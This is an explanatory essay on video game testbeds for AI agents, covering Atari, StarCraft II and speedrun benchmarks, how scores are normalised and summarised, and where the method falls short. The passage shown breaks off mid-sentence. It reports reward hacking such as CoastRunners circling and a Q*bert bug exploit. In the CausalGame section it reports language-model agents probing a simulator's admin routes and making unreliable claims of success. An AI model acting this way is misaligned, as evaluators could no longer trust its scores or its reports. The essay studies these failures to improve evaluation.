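# Why video games are used as standard tests for comparing learning and planning agents, and where the case falls short

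## What a video game testbed is and what is claimed for it

In artificial intelligence research, a testbed is a fixed set of tasks with a common interface, measure and procedure that researchers use to compare programs that work in quite different ways. A video game testbed takes its tasks from video games. Two programs play the same game under the same conditions, and the researchers compare their scores. The programs are agents, meaning they receive observations, choose actions and get a result that depends on those actions.

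In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) define a game as a formal system of rules with a variable, measurable outcome. Some outcomes are worth more than others, and an agent can influence the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state of play. They adapted this definition from one by the game scholar Jesper Juul, but dropped his requirement that the player exert effort and feel attached to the outcome, because a test of artificial intelligence cannot assume such a player from the start.

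AI researchers worked with board games before video games. Alan Turing regarded chess as an important subject for computer science, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program contained what is arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm, a method for learning from reward by trial and error. By the early 2000s, John Laird was arguing for the use of commercial video games in *Research in Human-Level AI Using Computer Games*. He argued that robots force researchers to solve hard problems of sensing and movement before they get to reasoning, and that virtual worlds are expensive to build from scratch. The shooting game *Unreal Tournament* cost $20 and came with level editors and a scripting language. Laird's group connected its reasoning software to *Quake II* and studied what a computer-controlled character needed in order to play like a human. The group used the game to develop one kind of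 agent. Ranking many kinds of agent against each other required a more formal setup, whose parts are easiest to see in an Atari game.

### One game, step by step

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) introduced software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware so that the original game code works on a modern computer.

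In *Space Invaders*, the player moves a laser cannon and shoots at invaders before they reach the Earth. The program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. On each step the environment sends the agent an observation, by default a single screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high with 128 possible colours, and the agent sends back an action. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. The *SpaceInvaders* page in the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), lists the only six that matter in this game: do nothing, fire, move right, move left, and each of the two moves combined with firing. The Atari 2600 console draws 60 frames a second at normal speed, while ALE can run at up to 6,000.

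The environment also returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. ALE reads the game's score and usually returns the change since the previous frame. If S(t) is the score after frame t, the reward is R(t) = S(t) − S(t−1). Invaders in the back rows are worth more points, so shooting them brings a larger reward. Over a whole game of T frames, the rewards add up to S(T) − S(0) because the intermediate scores cancel. Since the score starts at zero, this sum is the final score, so the agent that collects the most reward also has the highest score.

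An episode is one complete play of the game. It begins on the first frame after a reset command and ends at game over, which in *Space Invaders* means the player has lost every life or the invaders have landed. ALE can also cut an episode off after a set number of frames, which a few games need. In *Tennis*, for example, an agent could make an episode last forever by never serving.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. It can be as crude as two of the baselines that Bellemare and colleagues tested, one that pressed a random button on every frame and one that held down the same button for the entire episode. A policy can also be a large neural network or a search through possible futures, and it may give probabilities instead of one definite choice. The scheme also applies outside Atari. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide describes the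 same loop of reset, action, observation and reward, and gives moving a robot and making a trading decision as other examples of actions.

### Learning agents and planning agents

A learning agent usually starts without the rules of the game. It has a list of actions and finds out what they do by trying them. In *Space Invaders*, for example, it isn't told that the invaders speed up as their number falls. It acts, receives an observation and a reward, and adjusts its policy to make rewarding actions more likely. Bellemare and colleagues built learning agents using SARSA(λ), a classic method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action and corrects the estimate as rewards arrive. Each agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning turned off, to measure its performance. By then most of the computation was over, and choosing an action took little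 more than looking up the estimates.

A planning agent can play without practice, but it needs a model that gives the next situation and the reward for any action in any situation. In ALE the emulator can serve as the model, because a program can save the state of the game and return to it. Before each move, the planner simulates sequences of actions, adds up the rewards from each, and plays the first action of the most promising sequence. The planners in the 2012 experiments took around 15 seconds to choose each action.

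Planning is hard even with a perfect model of the game. With 18 actions available on each of 60 frames, an exhaustive search one second ahead would take 18^60 simulation steps, or about 10^75, so a planner has to choose which futures to simulate. Bellemare and colleagues used two search methods. Breadth-first search explored all branches equally and could look about a third of a second ahead. UCT ran more simulations on the branches that had scored well so far, while still giving some to the rest, so it searched the good branches more deeply.

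The two kinds overlap. An agent can learn a model of the game from its own play and then plan with it. Language models that play games have already learned a lot from text before playing a particular game, and they may also reason at length before each move.

### What "standardised" requires

A difference in scores reflects a difference between agents only if everything else stays the same. Researchers have to specify a game's settings as well as its title, since *Space Invaders* on the Atari has 16 game modes and two difficulty settings. They also have to use the same interface, because ALE can supply the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and an agent that reads memory faces a different problem from one that reads pixels. Finally, they need one measure, such as the average score over the evaluation episodes, and one procedure, which covers how much practice an agent gets,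 how often it may act and when an episode stops.

In the ALE paper, agents chose an action every fifth frame, or 12 times a second, and an episode lasted at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. For the learning agents, Bellemare and colleagues repeated training and evaluation 30 times per game and averaged the results. In machine learning it is bad practice to judge a method on the data used to train it, and they applied the same principle to games by adjusting their methods on only five games and then testing them on 50 others. They drew the 50 at random from 123 games on Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari titles. Those 123 had their own article and a single-player mode, ran in ALE, and were not prototypes or adult-themed. They wrote that a method should ideally be run on the test games only once, with no chance to change it afterwards.

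Shared software and version names help standardize these tests. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that gives environments and training algorithms a common interface, so that researchers can move an algorithm from one environment to another without rewriting it. In the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation, the label "v5" on an Atari game refers to a specific set of defaults, including the type of observation and the number of frames each action lasts. The maintainers once offered 960 registered versions of the Atari games and have since cut them to 210. ALE is still in active use and development, and the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list a new version on 29 May 2026.

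### ALE's three requirements

Tasks can be badly chosen even when the test procedure is uniform. Bellemare and colleagues thought that testing general ability on a handful of problems was flawed by definition, because developers come to fit their method to those problems and nobody counts the expert effort needed to adapt it to new ones. They wanted a set of tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality. Each task should be interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and an independent party should have created it, to keep out the experimenter's bias.

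"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" presents Atari games as meeting its requirements for a testbed. Developers had written over 500 games for the console, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventure games, all for human players. The requirement that problems come from an independent source was a response to existing research competitions. The research community supplied most of the problems in those competitions, and they tended to reflect what researchers were already working on. Many competitions also gave the agent a summary of the situation, such as the location of each robot, whereas in ALE the agent has to work out what is on the screen.

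Bellemare and colleagues illustrated their argument by comparing Atari's *Pong* with versions that researchers had built for experiments. Games in the research versions lasted 200 to 1,000 steps, and objects followed simple mechanics. Atari's version can easily last 10,000 steps, and its paddle responds so irregularly that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. They considered such quirks an advantage, as a sample of the unexpected complexity that people deal with. They also liked the console's limits, because its 128 bytes of working memory restrict how complicated a game can be and a modern computer can emulate it very fast. If programs master the Atari, researchers could move on to the Commodore 64, then the Nintendo, and so on towards current consoles.

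### The six advantages

Five years later, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a testbed based on a single, far harder game, *StarCraft II*. The AI company DeepMind built this research interface, the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), with the game's developer, Blizzard. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time until one has destroyed all the other's buildings. Each player sees little beyond the area around their own units, and at any moment there are roughly 10^8 possible actions. SC2LE also includes seven mini-games that isolate parts of the full game.

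In the same paper they stated the general case for computer games as a way to compare learning and planning methods on standardised tasks. It has six points:

1. Games have clear and objective measures of success.
2. Games usually put out a rich stream of observations, which suits deep neural networks.
3. Outsiders have already made games difficult and interesting for human players, so researchers cannot adjust the challenge to make it easier for their own algorithms.
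4. Games run anywhere with the same interface and the same behaviour, which makes it easy to give other researchers exactly the same challenge.
5. Some games have a pool of keen human players, so that researchers can compare an agent with highly skilled people.
6. Games are simulations, and researchers can control them precisely and run them in large numbers.

The list takes up one paragraph in the paper's survey of related work, and the paper gives no separate evidence for the individual points. Its main example is ALE, which it says lets researchers compare scores across publications and algorithms. The third point is close to ALE's requirement of an independent party. None of the six points matches ALE's requirement of variety, which is perhaps natural in a paper about one game.

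### What the 2011 paper had already argued

Schaul and colleagues had already made several of these points in 2011, when they collected eleven arguments for games as testbeds. Their "natural reward function" argument covers almost all of the first point. A game comes with a score, which is often fine-grained enough to separate weak players from each other as well as strong ones. Their argument about speed partly covers the sixth. Many video games run thousands of times faster than real time, and a *Super Mario Bros* competition at the time could run a couple of hundred games a second. They made a weaker version of the fourth point, that games are cheap and widely available, sometimes with their source code. On the fifth, they noted that a person can judge an agent by playing against it. The third appears outside the list, in their remarks that commercial pressure yields well-tuned problems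 as a side effect and that competition games are designed not to suit any particular algorithm. They did not treat rich observations as an advantage, but listed input as one of the ways in which games differ, from the few integers that describe a poker hand to the several megabytes of an image in the shooter *Halo*.

Schaul and colleagues also made arguments that the 2017 list left out. Because people learn most games by playing them, games tend to have a long, smooth learning curve, so an agent with very little skill still does better than one with none, and there is plenty of room to improve. Some games, such as Go, have great depth even though their rules fit in a few lines. By 2011, computers had beaten people at chess and checkers but came nowhere near the best players of Go or *StarCraft*, so there was both reason for hope and work left to do. Most people know what a game is, which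 makes a result easier to explain than one in theorem proving. Students like working on games, and the games industry has money. Schaul and colleagues then compared the alternatives on the same eleven criteria and found that physical robots fell short of games on seven, including speed, cost and the lack of a natural reward.

Their last argument was diversity, and it mattered most to what they were trying to do, which was to measure general intelligence. They started from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which the intelligence of an agent π is

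Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

a sum over all computable environments μ. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute K in general, and the formula takes no account of how long the agent needs to choose. Schaul and colleagues proposed a workable substitute: write games in a special description language, replace K with a measure that counts the length of the description and the time the game takes to run, limit the agent's time, and test it on a random sample. A longer test would then draw more games and give a better estimate. No single game could stand for intelligence in such a scheme, however good its score or its graphics.

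Two testbeds from 2026 also use many games rather than one. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) want to test machines on all the games that people could invent for each other and enjoy. As a first step, they used a language model, with human testers, to rebuild 100 popular App Store and Steam titles as short games that people and models play through the same interface. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) wrote new turn-based puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs to work out the game and finish it. The set has 135 games, 25 of them public, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model unfamiliar environments.

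## Clear measures of success within one game

The first of the six advantages Vinyals and colleagues list is that games have clear, objective measures of success, but they do not separate two senses of "objective." A measure is judge-free if software computes it and nobody has to assess the play. It is faithful if better play earns a higher number. Almost any game with a score or a winner has a judge-free measure, but whether that measure is also faithful depends on the game and on what the agent can do in it.

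A measure of success that needs no human judge makes large experiments practical. In the first ALE experiments, each learning method played about nine million episodes across 55 games, too many for people to rate. Human judgement enters only once, when a programmer adds a game to ALE by writing code that defines the reward and the end of the game. The same code then applies to every agent.

How well a score measures success varies from game to game. In *Pong*, the first player to reach 21 points wins, so the score determines the result. *Space Invaders* can't be won, because new waves keep coming, so the score is the only result. A racing game with bonus points has both a score and a finishing order, and an agent can collect many points without finishing the race.

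### Games where doing nothing scored best

In the paper that introduced ALE, Bellemare and colleagues found that their learning agents beat the simple baselines in 40 of the 55 games. But the best policy was to do nothing in *Tennis*, the basketball game *Double Dunk*, and *Journey Escape*, in which a rock band dodges fans and photographers.

Games such as *Tennis* take points away as well as giving them, so an agent that never plays a point finishes on zero, while one that tries and loses finishes below zero. Winning a point in *Tennis* takes a fairly elaborate sequence of actions, but very simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing one. A learner that starts out pressing buttons at random therefore receives many penalties before its first reward, and learns to stay out of the rally.

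In a real match, the umpire would penalise a player who refused to serve. Atari Tennis has no such penalty, so an agent that never serves gets a score of zero when ALE's five-minute limit ends the episode. The score is accurate, since the idle agent did lose fewer points, but it ranks a policy with no tennis skill above one that can return a few balls. A researcher could force the agent to serve, but that would change a task that was supposed to come from an independent party.

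### Loops and bugs

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI. In some games an agent can get the highest score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They still used the score because it was the most common measure.

The best-known loop, which OpenAI described in 2016, comes from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. People understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it circled and knocked down the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

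Two years later, Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained Atari agents by a form of evolution. They made many slightly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play, and combined the best scorers into the next network. In *Q\*bert* the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. One agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid after it. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to win it back, so it kept doing this. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out.

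The score in *CoastRunners* measured something other than racing, so even a perfectly programmed version would have rewarded the circling boat. In *Q\*bert*, players do aim for a high score, and the problem was a bug in the program. A person who found the same bug in an arcade might well have topped the high-score table and been proud of it. Whether that counts as good play depends on convention among players, not on the software. Planning agents face the same problem because they also choose whatever leads to the most points. A planner that searched far enough ahead to see the targets reappear would also have good reason to circle the lagoon.

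Learning agents often train on something slightly different from the score that researchers report. Machado and colleagues describe agents that keep only the sign of each reward, so that every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. Programmers do this because the size of rewards varies wildly between games and they want one set of settings to work everywhere. In *Space Invaders*, such an agent gets the same reward for a back-row invader as for a cheap one in front. Most agents also learn to maximise a discounted sum,

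R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …, with γ below 1,

in which later rewards count for less, while researchers grade them on the plain total. Agents trained on the discounted sum generally do better on the plain total too. So there is nothing wrong with training on a stand-in for the real goal, provided that somebody grades the result on the real goal.

*NetHack* shows the risk of judging agents by the same substitute score they are trained on. To win this dungeon game, or "ascend", the player must go down through dozens of levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back out, which very few people manage. An agent rewarded only for ascending would almost never receive a reward, so researchers commonly train on the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents raised this score while neglecting the progress towards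 ascension it was meant to encourage.

### Shortcuts outside the game

An Atari agent can only move a joystick and press a button, so it can exploit flaws in the game but can't tamper with the software that keeps the score. Agents built on language models often have a command line as well, which may let them tamper with that software.

*CausalGame* (2026) tested whether agents could work out causes and effects in games by running experiments. In early runs, some of the agents' reports were suspiciously well informed, and the researchers traced this to a leak in the interface between the agents and the game. When given a command line, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest coding model in the test, often probed the simulator's web interface instead of the mechanism it was supposed to study. In one session it worked out the scenario's trap, a change in the environment, from the name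 of a data field. In some sessions, agents tried to reset the game through an administrator's route after a failed submission. The researchers then masked the revealing identifier and blocked the agents' access to the administration and configuration routes.

They regard this as a property of the agent, not of their particular leak. That seems right about the tendency, but the test's design created the opportunity, and they could remove it once they noticed it. They noticed it because they read the reports and found them too good. They also found that an agent's claim of success was unreliable, so a testbed for such agents has to check the result itself.

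### StarCraft II's two rewards

Vinyals and colleagues offered two rewards, one faithful to the goal of winning and one easier to learn from. The first is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the match. They call this the reward they really care about, but it is extremely sparse. Their agents acted about 180 times a minute, so in a twenty-minute game an agent makes around 3,600 decisions and then receives a single number, which doesn't show which decisions mattered. A planner that searches only a few seconds ahead does no better, because every future it simulates returns zero.

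The other reward uses the Blizzard score, which human players see on the screen at the end of a match. SC2LE makes the running score available at every step, so that its changes can serve as rewards. The score adds up

resources in hand + upgrades researched + units and buildings, finished or under construction.

In StarCraft II, mining 50 minerals raises a player's score. Spending them on a marine leaves the score unchanged, because the score counts the marine at its cost, but losing the marine lowers it. The agent therefore gets feedback within seconds. However, destroying an enemy army adds nothing to the score, and each soldier lost in the attack lowers it, even though a player can win only by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the score correlates "to some extent" with winning.

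Neither reward produced a competent player of the full game in the experiments. Agents trained on the Blizzard score only kept their workers mining, which raises the score steadily. Agents trained on wins and losses found no workable strategy. The most successful of them used the Terran faction's ability to lift its buildings off the ground and moved them out of reach, so the built-in opponent could not finish the match within the time limit. This resembles the *Tennis* result, except that a tie at *StarCraft II* really is better than a loss. Even a reward that accurately reflects success can lead an agent to avoid playing the game if it finds no better strategy.

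A win also depends on who the opponent is. *StarCraft II* has ten levels of built-in opponent that follow handwritten rules, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map. Their strategies are narrow, so an agent can learn to beat them without learning much about the game in general. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reduces this risk by using many opponents. Language models get one hour each to write a program that plays the original game's expansion, *StarCraft: Brood War*. Their score depends on how often that program wins against a roster of others, on a scale where the best human-written program is set at 100 and the weakest demonstration program at 0. If a match has no winner after 60 minutes, the side with the higher score for units killed and buildings destroyed wins. That score is also a stand-in for winning, but it suits this purpose better than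 the Blizzard score because a program that only mines or hides earns nothing from it.

### Games without a single goal

Some games have no clear overall measure of success. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an article on a paper by the New York University computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues, gives the western *Red Dead Redemption* as an example. Its missions have clear outcomes, such as stealing a horse or shooting a villain, but it is much less clear what it would mean to win a game whose point is to live as a morally troubled outlaw. Togelius and his colleagues want to see AI play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the App Store after as much practice as a person would need. To apply that test to a game like *Red Dead Redemption*, somebody would first have to decide what counts as having played it.

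*Minecraft* has a final monster, but players are free to ignore it, and many spend their time building. Researchers who use the game therefore have to supply their own measure of success. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) points out that MineDojo, a research platform built on the game, and Voyager, a language-model agent that plays it, both count what an agent acquires, in items and skills. This measure is reasonable and needs no judge, but it reflects the researchers' idea of success, and a player who spent a month building a cathedral would score badly on it.

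The need for a numerical score affects which games become tests. Arcade games had scores from the start, because trying for a high score kept players inserting coins, so they needed little alteration to be used in a testbed. Games that centre on story, building or socialising are either left out or given a goal that their designers never set. For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues required each of the 100 rebuilt games to have a score that rises with progress. A high average across game testbeds therefore covers only the kinds of play that are easy to score.

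### SpeedrunBench

One way to measure success accurately is to use speedrunning, an existing competition in which players try to finish a game, or part of one, in the shortest time. The speedrunning community decides in advance what counts as a valid run, including whether players may use glitches. A run that exploited a bug like the one in *Q\*bert* would be valid only in a category that allows glitches.

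In October 2026, Fujinuma and colleagues turned this practice into a test for language-model agents. It has nine games: *Super Mario Brothers*, *Super Mario Land*, *Pokémon Blue/Red*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Civilization I*, the maze puzzle *Astray*, *SuperTux*, *Tuxemon* and *SuperTuxKart*. The last three are open-source games that resemble the Mario, Pokémon and Mario Kart titles but are much less well known. Most tasks cover part of a game, such as the first level or the first gym badge.

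Agents play in three settings. In the online setting, an agent looks at the current screen and chooses the next action or short series of actions. In the two offline settings, it submits a whole run as a list of button presses, one per frame, and learns whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames. It then edits the list, usually for 200 turns. The agent starts with nothing in one offline setting and with a slow run that already works in the other.

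Completion time distinguishes agents that a pass/fail score would rate as equal. Three models reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* in the online setting, but their times differed widely. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Claude Opus 5 took roughly four times as long (160,021 frames), GPT-5.6 Sol seven times (283,474) and Grok 4.6 nearly twelve times (477,140). No agent matched a human record on any game under the standard budget, and the best one took more than twice the record time on average. The models date from the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The test will also be hard to max out, because a faster run may always exist and proving that none does is usually impractical.

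The working run turned out to be a handicap. On the first *SuperTux* level, five of the six models that tried both offline settings finished about four to five times faster when they started from nothing, because the models that had a slow route mostly polished it. GLM 5.2 was the exception and reached the goal only when it was given a run to start from. What freed the others from the slow route was more testing. When Fujinuma and colleagues let agents try up to 200 candidate runs in each turn before submitting one, the same models broke away from it:

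| Frames to finish the *SuperTux* level, starting from a 9,498-frame run | One verdict per turn | Up to 200 trial runs per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 |

Time is a very clear measure, but which model is better still depends on how many attempts each one gets. The order of the four models reverses completely from one column to the other. The gaps in the first column are small, so that ranking shouldn't be given too much weight, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from last place to within 7% of the human record. On *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after testing 220,000 runs over about 114 hours.

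The main safeguard on scoring is that agents in the offline settings submit only button presses, not a time. The benchmark replays the presses from a fixed starting point, checks that the run reaches the goal and counts the frames itself, so an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting success. Because the games are deterministic, the same presses always give the same result. Most runs also allow only one verdict per turn, which stops an agent from getting ahead by making many guesses. In one *Astray* experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues also denied agents access to the game, the browser and the documentation. In another, they allowed the game and its documentation, so agents could load the maze and simulate it themselves. For comparison with humans, they used verified runs from Speedrun.com.

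None of this stops an agent from using a glitch in the game, and glitches are often legitimate in speedrunning. The human record in *Mario Kart 64* depends on a shortcut that skips most of the track. Every model drove the full course and so was slower than the record.

Speed measures success better in some of the nine games than in others. Speed is the goal of a racing game. In *Civilization I*, though, the task is to reach turn 10 in as few frames as possible, and presumably the quickest way to do that is to do very little on each turn, which has almost nothing to do with building a civilisation. No model improved its time there in 100 turns.

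Model rankings also did not carry over from one game to a very similar one. Fujinuma and colleagues ran ten models on both *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon*, each time starting from a working run, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.18. They suggest the models know *Pokémon* from their training data. The evidence for that is weak, since no model improved the *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, and rankings based on such small differences are mostly noise.

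## Comparing scores across many games

Each game has its own scale for points, so scores that rank agents well within one game can't simply be averaged with scores from other games. Two learning agents from the ALE paper show the problem. RAM read the console's memory, and BASS used a coarse map of the colours on the screen. In *Boxing*, RAM averaged 44 points and BASS 16. In the adventure game *H.E.R.O.*, RAM averaged 3,281 and BASS 6,459. Averaged over both games, BASS leads by about 3,240 to 1,660. *Boxing* barely affects this result because RAM's 28-point lead there is less than 1% of BASS's lead in *H.E.R.O.*, where the programmers happened to award points in larger numbers.

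### Putting games on one scale

The usual remedy is to rescale each score:

z = (score − low) / (high − low)

The normalized score z is 0 for an agent that matches the low reference score and 1 for an agent that matches the high one. Subtracting the low score removes the game's starting point, and dividing by the difference between the two removes its unit. The meaning of z depends on the choice of reference scores, and Bellemare and colleagues compared three choices.

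The first method divided each learner's score by the random agent's average score. In *Freeway*, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road, random play scores close to zero, so the learners' 10 to 20 points became normalized scores in the thousands. In *Asteroids*, no learner got above 1, meaning none beat random play. The result also depends on the game's starting score. If random play scores 10 and a learner scores 50, the learner's normalized score is 5, but if the game started everyone at 1,000 points, it would be 1,050/1,010, or about 1.04.

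Another way to set the scale was to use simple baselines. Bellemare and colleagues ran 37 of them: a random player, 18 agents that each held down one action, and 18 that did so 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. In each game, the worst baseline score became 0 and the best became 1, so a score above 1 meant that an agent had beaten every baseline. In the space shooter *Zaxxon*, the best baseline averaged about 2 points, while a learning agent called LSH averaged 3,365, which is well over a thousand on the new scale. This one game made LSH look far better than its rivals on average.

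The third range ran from the worst to the best of the competing algorithms. It keeps every score between 0 and 1, but a 1 only means that an algorithm was the best of the group. BASS got 1.0 in *Venture*, although no agent came close to a human's score. The scale can also shift whenever somebody adds an algorithm to the comparison. With only two algorithms, each gets 0 or 1 on every game, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

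Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest a game allows doesn't make them comparable across games either. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of one task with scores from −100 to 10, where random play gets about 0, and another with scores from 10 to 1,000, where random play gets about 20. When both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, random play gets about 0.91 on the first task and 0.01 on the second.

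Most Atari researchers now use the human-normalised score, which became standard after a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. Low is the random agent's score R and high is a reference human's score H, usually that of a professional games tester:

human-normalised score = (score − R) / |H − R|

The vertical bars make the denominator positive even if the human did worse than random play. This happened in the ALE paper, whose human player was a beginner who had never played Atari games. The table applies the formula to the five games for which the paper's main text gives that player's scores.

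| Game | Random play | Human beginner | RAM, normalised | BASS, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 288 | 620 | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| *Seaquest* | 108 | 156 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| *Boxing* | −1 | −2 | 45 | 17 |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 712 | 6,087 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| *Zaxxon* | 0 | 820 | 0.37 | 2.52 |

RAM now has an average of 11.6 and BASS 6.8, even though BASS scored higher on three of the five games. *Boxing* supplies 45 of RAM's 58 total points, because the beginner and the random player were only one point apart and the formula divides by that gap. Human normalisation gives every game the same unit, but one game can still dominate the average if its human reference score barely differs from random play.

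### Five ways to summarise the scores

Suppose that agents A and B play the same four games, with these human-normalised scores:

- A: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 20
- B: 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number of scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the scores that remain after removing the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. A score distribution is a curve that shows the share of scores above each possible level.

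| Statistic | A | B | Useful for finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 | 1.0 | how many human-sized scores the agent collects per game |
| Median | 0.5 | 1.0 | what level the agent reaches on half of the games |
| Interquartile mean | 0.5 | 1.0 | how well it does on average, leaving out its best and worst results |
| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.99 | by what factor one agent typically beats another |
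| Score distribution, at a level of 0.7 | 25% | 100% | on how many games the agent reaches a chosen standard |

If agent A scores far below human level on three games and twenty times the human score on a fourth, while agent B scores at about human level on all four, A has the higher mean. But B is the better choice for someone who wants a generally competent player. The mean would be the right guide only if A's high score on one game made up for its weak play on the other three, which is hard to believe of most games.

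The tie in the geometric mean is exact. On the first three games, B's score is 4, 2.5 and 1.67 times A's, and these factors multiply to 16.7. On the fourth, A's score is 16.7 times B's. The reference human's performance cancels out of these ratios, which is the main attraction of the geometric mean. If the tester had been twenty times better at the fourth game, A's score of 20 would become 1 and B's 1.2 would become 0.06. The arithmetic means would then be 0.55 for A and 0.72 for B, so B would overtake A although neither agent had changed. The geometric means would still tie.

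A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues set the median human score at 100 on each game, raised model scores below 1 to 1, lowered those above 10,000 to 10,000, and took the geometric mean. The best of the seven 2025 models they tested scored 8.5. But the models scored under 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, so about a third of the scores in the average were the floor value of 1. With a floor of 0.1, a model that scored zero on 35 of the 100 games would have had less than half its reported average. The floor is a reasonable fix, but the average depends heavily on its value.

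The median and the interquartile mean have a weakness too, because they can hide an agent's failures. An agent's scores could fall to zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median, and it could fail completely on its worst quarter of games without changing its interquartile mean.

With real agents, the choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports results for several methods on 56 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The methods include IMPALA, an established learning algorithm, and IMPALA-Macro, a variant that picks several actions at a time. The variant scored higher on the mean (18.0 to 16.6) but lower on the interquartile mean (2.7 to 3.2). The margins of error didn't overlap on either statistic, so the reversal isn't noise that more runs would remove. The variant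 does better on the games with very high scores and worse on those in the middle.

### Letting each game vote

Ranking the agents within each game avoids rescaling their scores. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, describe a general video game playing competition that awards points for each agent's place in each game, as Formula 1 does in each race. But they recommend absolute measures for benchmarks, because a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which other agents took part.

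The ranking also depends on how the votes are counted. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each Atari game as a voter that ranks eight learning agents, a human and a random player. Under two voting rules that compare the candidates in pairs, Rainbow, a 2018 agent that adds several improvements to Mnih's 2015 Deep Q-Network (DQN), comes first and the human seventh. Under the single transferable vote, which starts from each voter's first choice, the human comes first and Rainbow second. This is probably because the human is the best player on the games that every agent plays badly, but an ordinary one elsewhere. Voting avoids comparing scores in different units, but somebody still has to decide whether many middling places are worth more than a few wins.

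*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) extends the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, to players who can rank their options but can't put numbers on them. One of its two test cases is the evaluation of Atari agents.

### Rankings from three runs

So far we have treated each agent's score on a game as fixed, but a learning agent's score can vary widely between training runs, because training starts from random settings and involves random exploration. *MHWA* (2026) tested a new agent on 14 Atari games and lists its three runs separately. In *Atlantis*, they scored about 3.3 million, 1.1 million and 0.7 million.

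Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how far luck of this kind had affected published rankings. They used the Atari 100k benchmark, which has 26 games and allows an agent only about two hours of play on each. Most papers had reported median scores from three or five runs, without a margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known agents 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small samples of these runs, as if each sample were a separate study, and computed the median of each.

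The medians varied so much that a published ranking of two agents, OTR and DER, was probably the wrong way round. Small samples also biased the median, and the size and direction of the bias depended on the agent. For an agent called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which was over a third of its lead over a rival. When SPR was compared with a copy whose scores had been artificially raised, it took 25 runs to detect an improvement of 25% and 100 runs to detect one of 10%. Researchers needed closer to 50–100 runs on this benchmark, rather than the 20 or 30 generally believed to be enough.

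Few groups can afford that. Five runs on each of 50 or more games under the standard Atari procedure already take over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed ways to get more out of a small number of runs:

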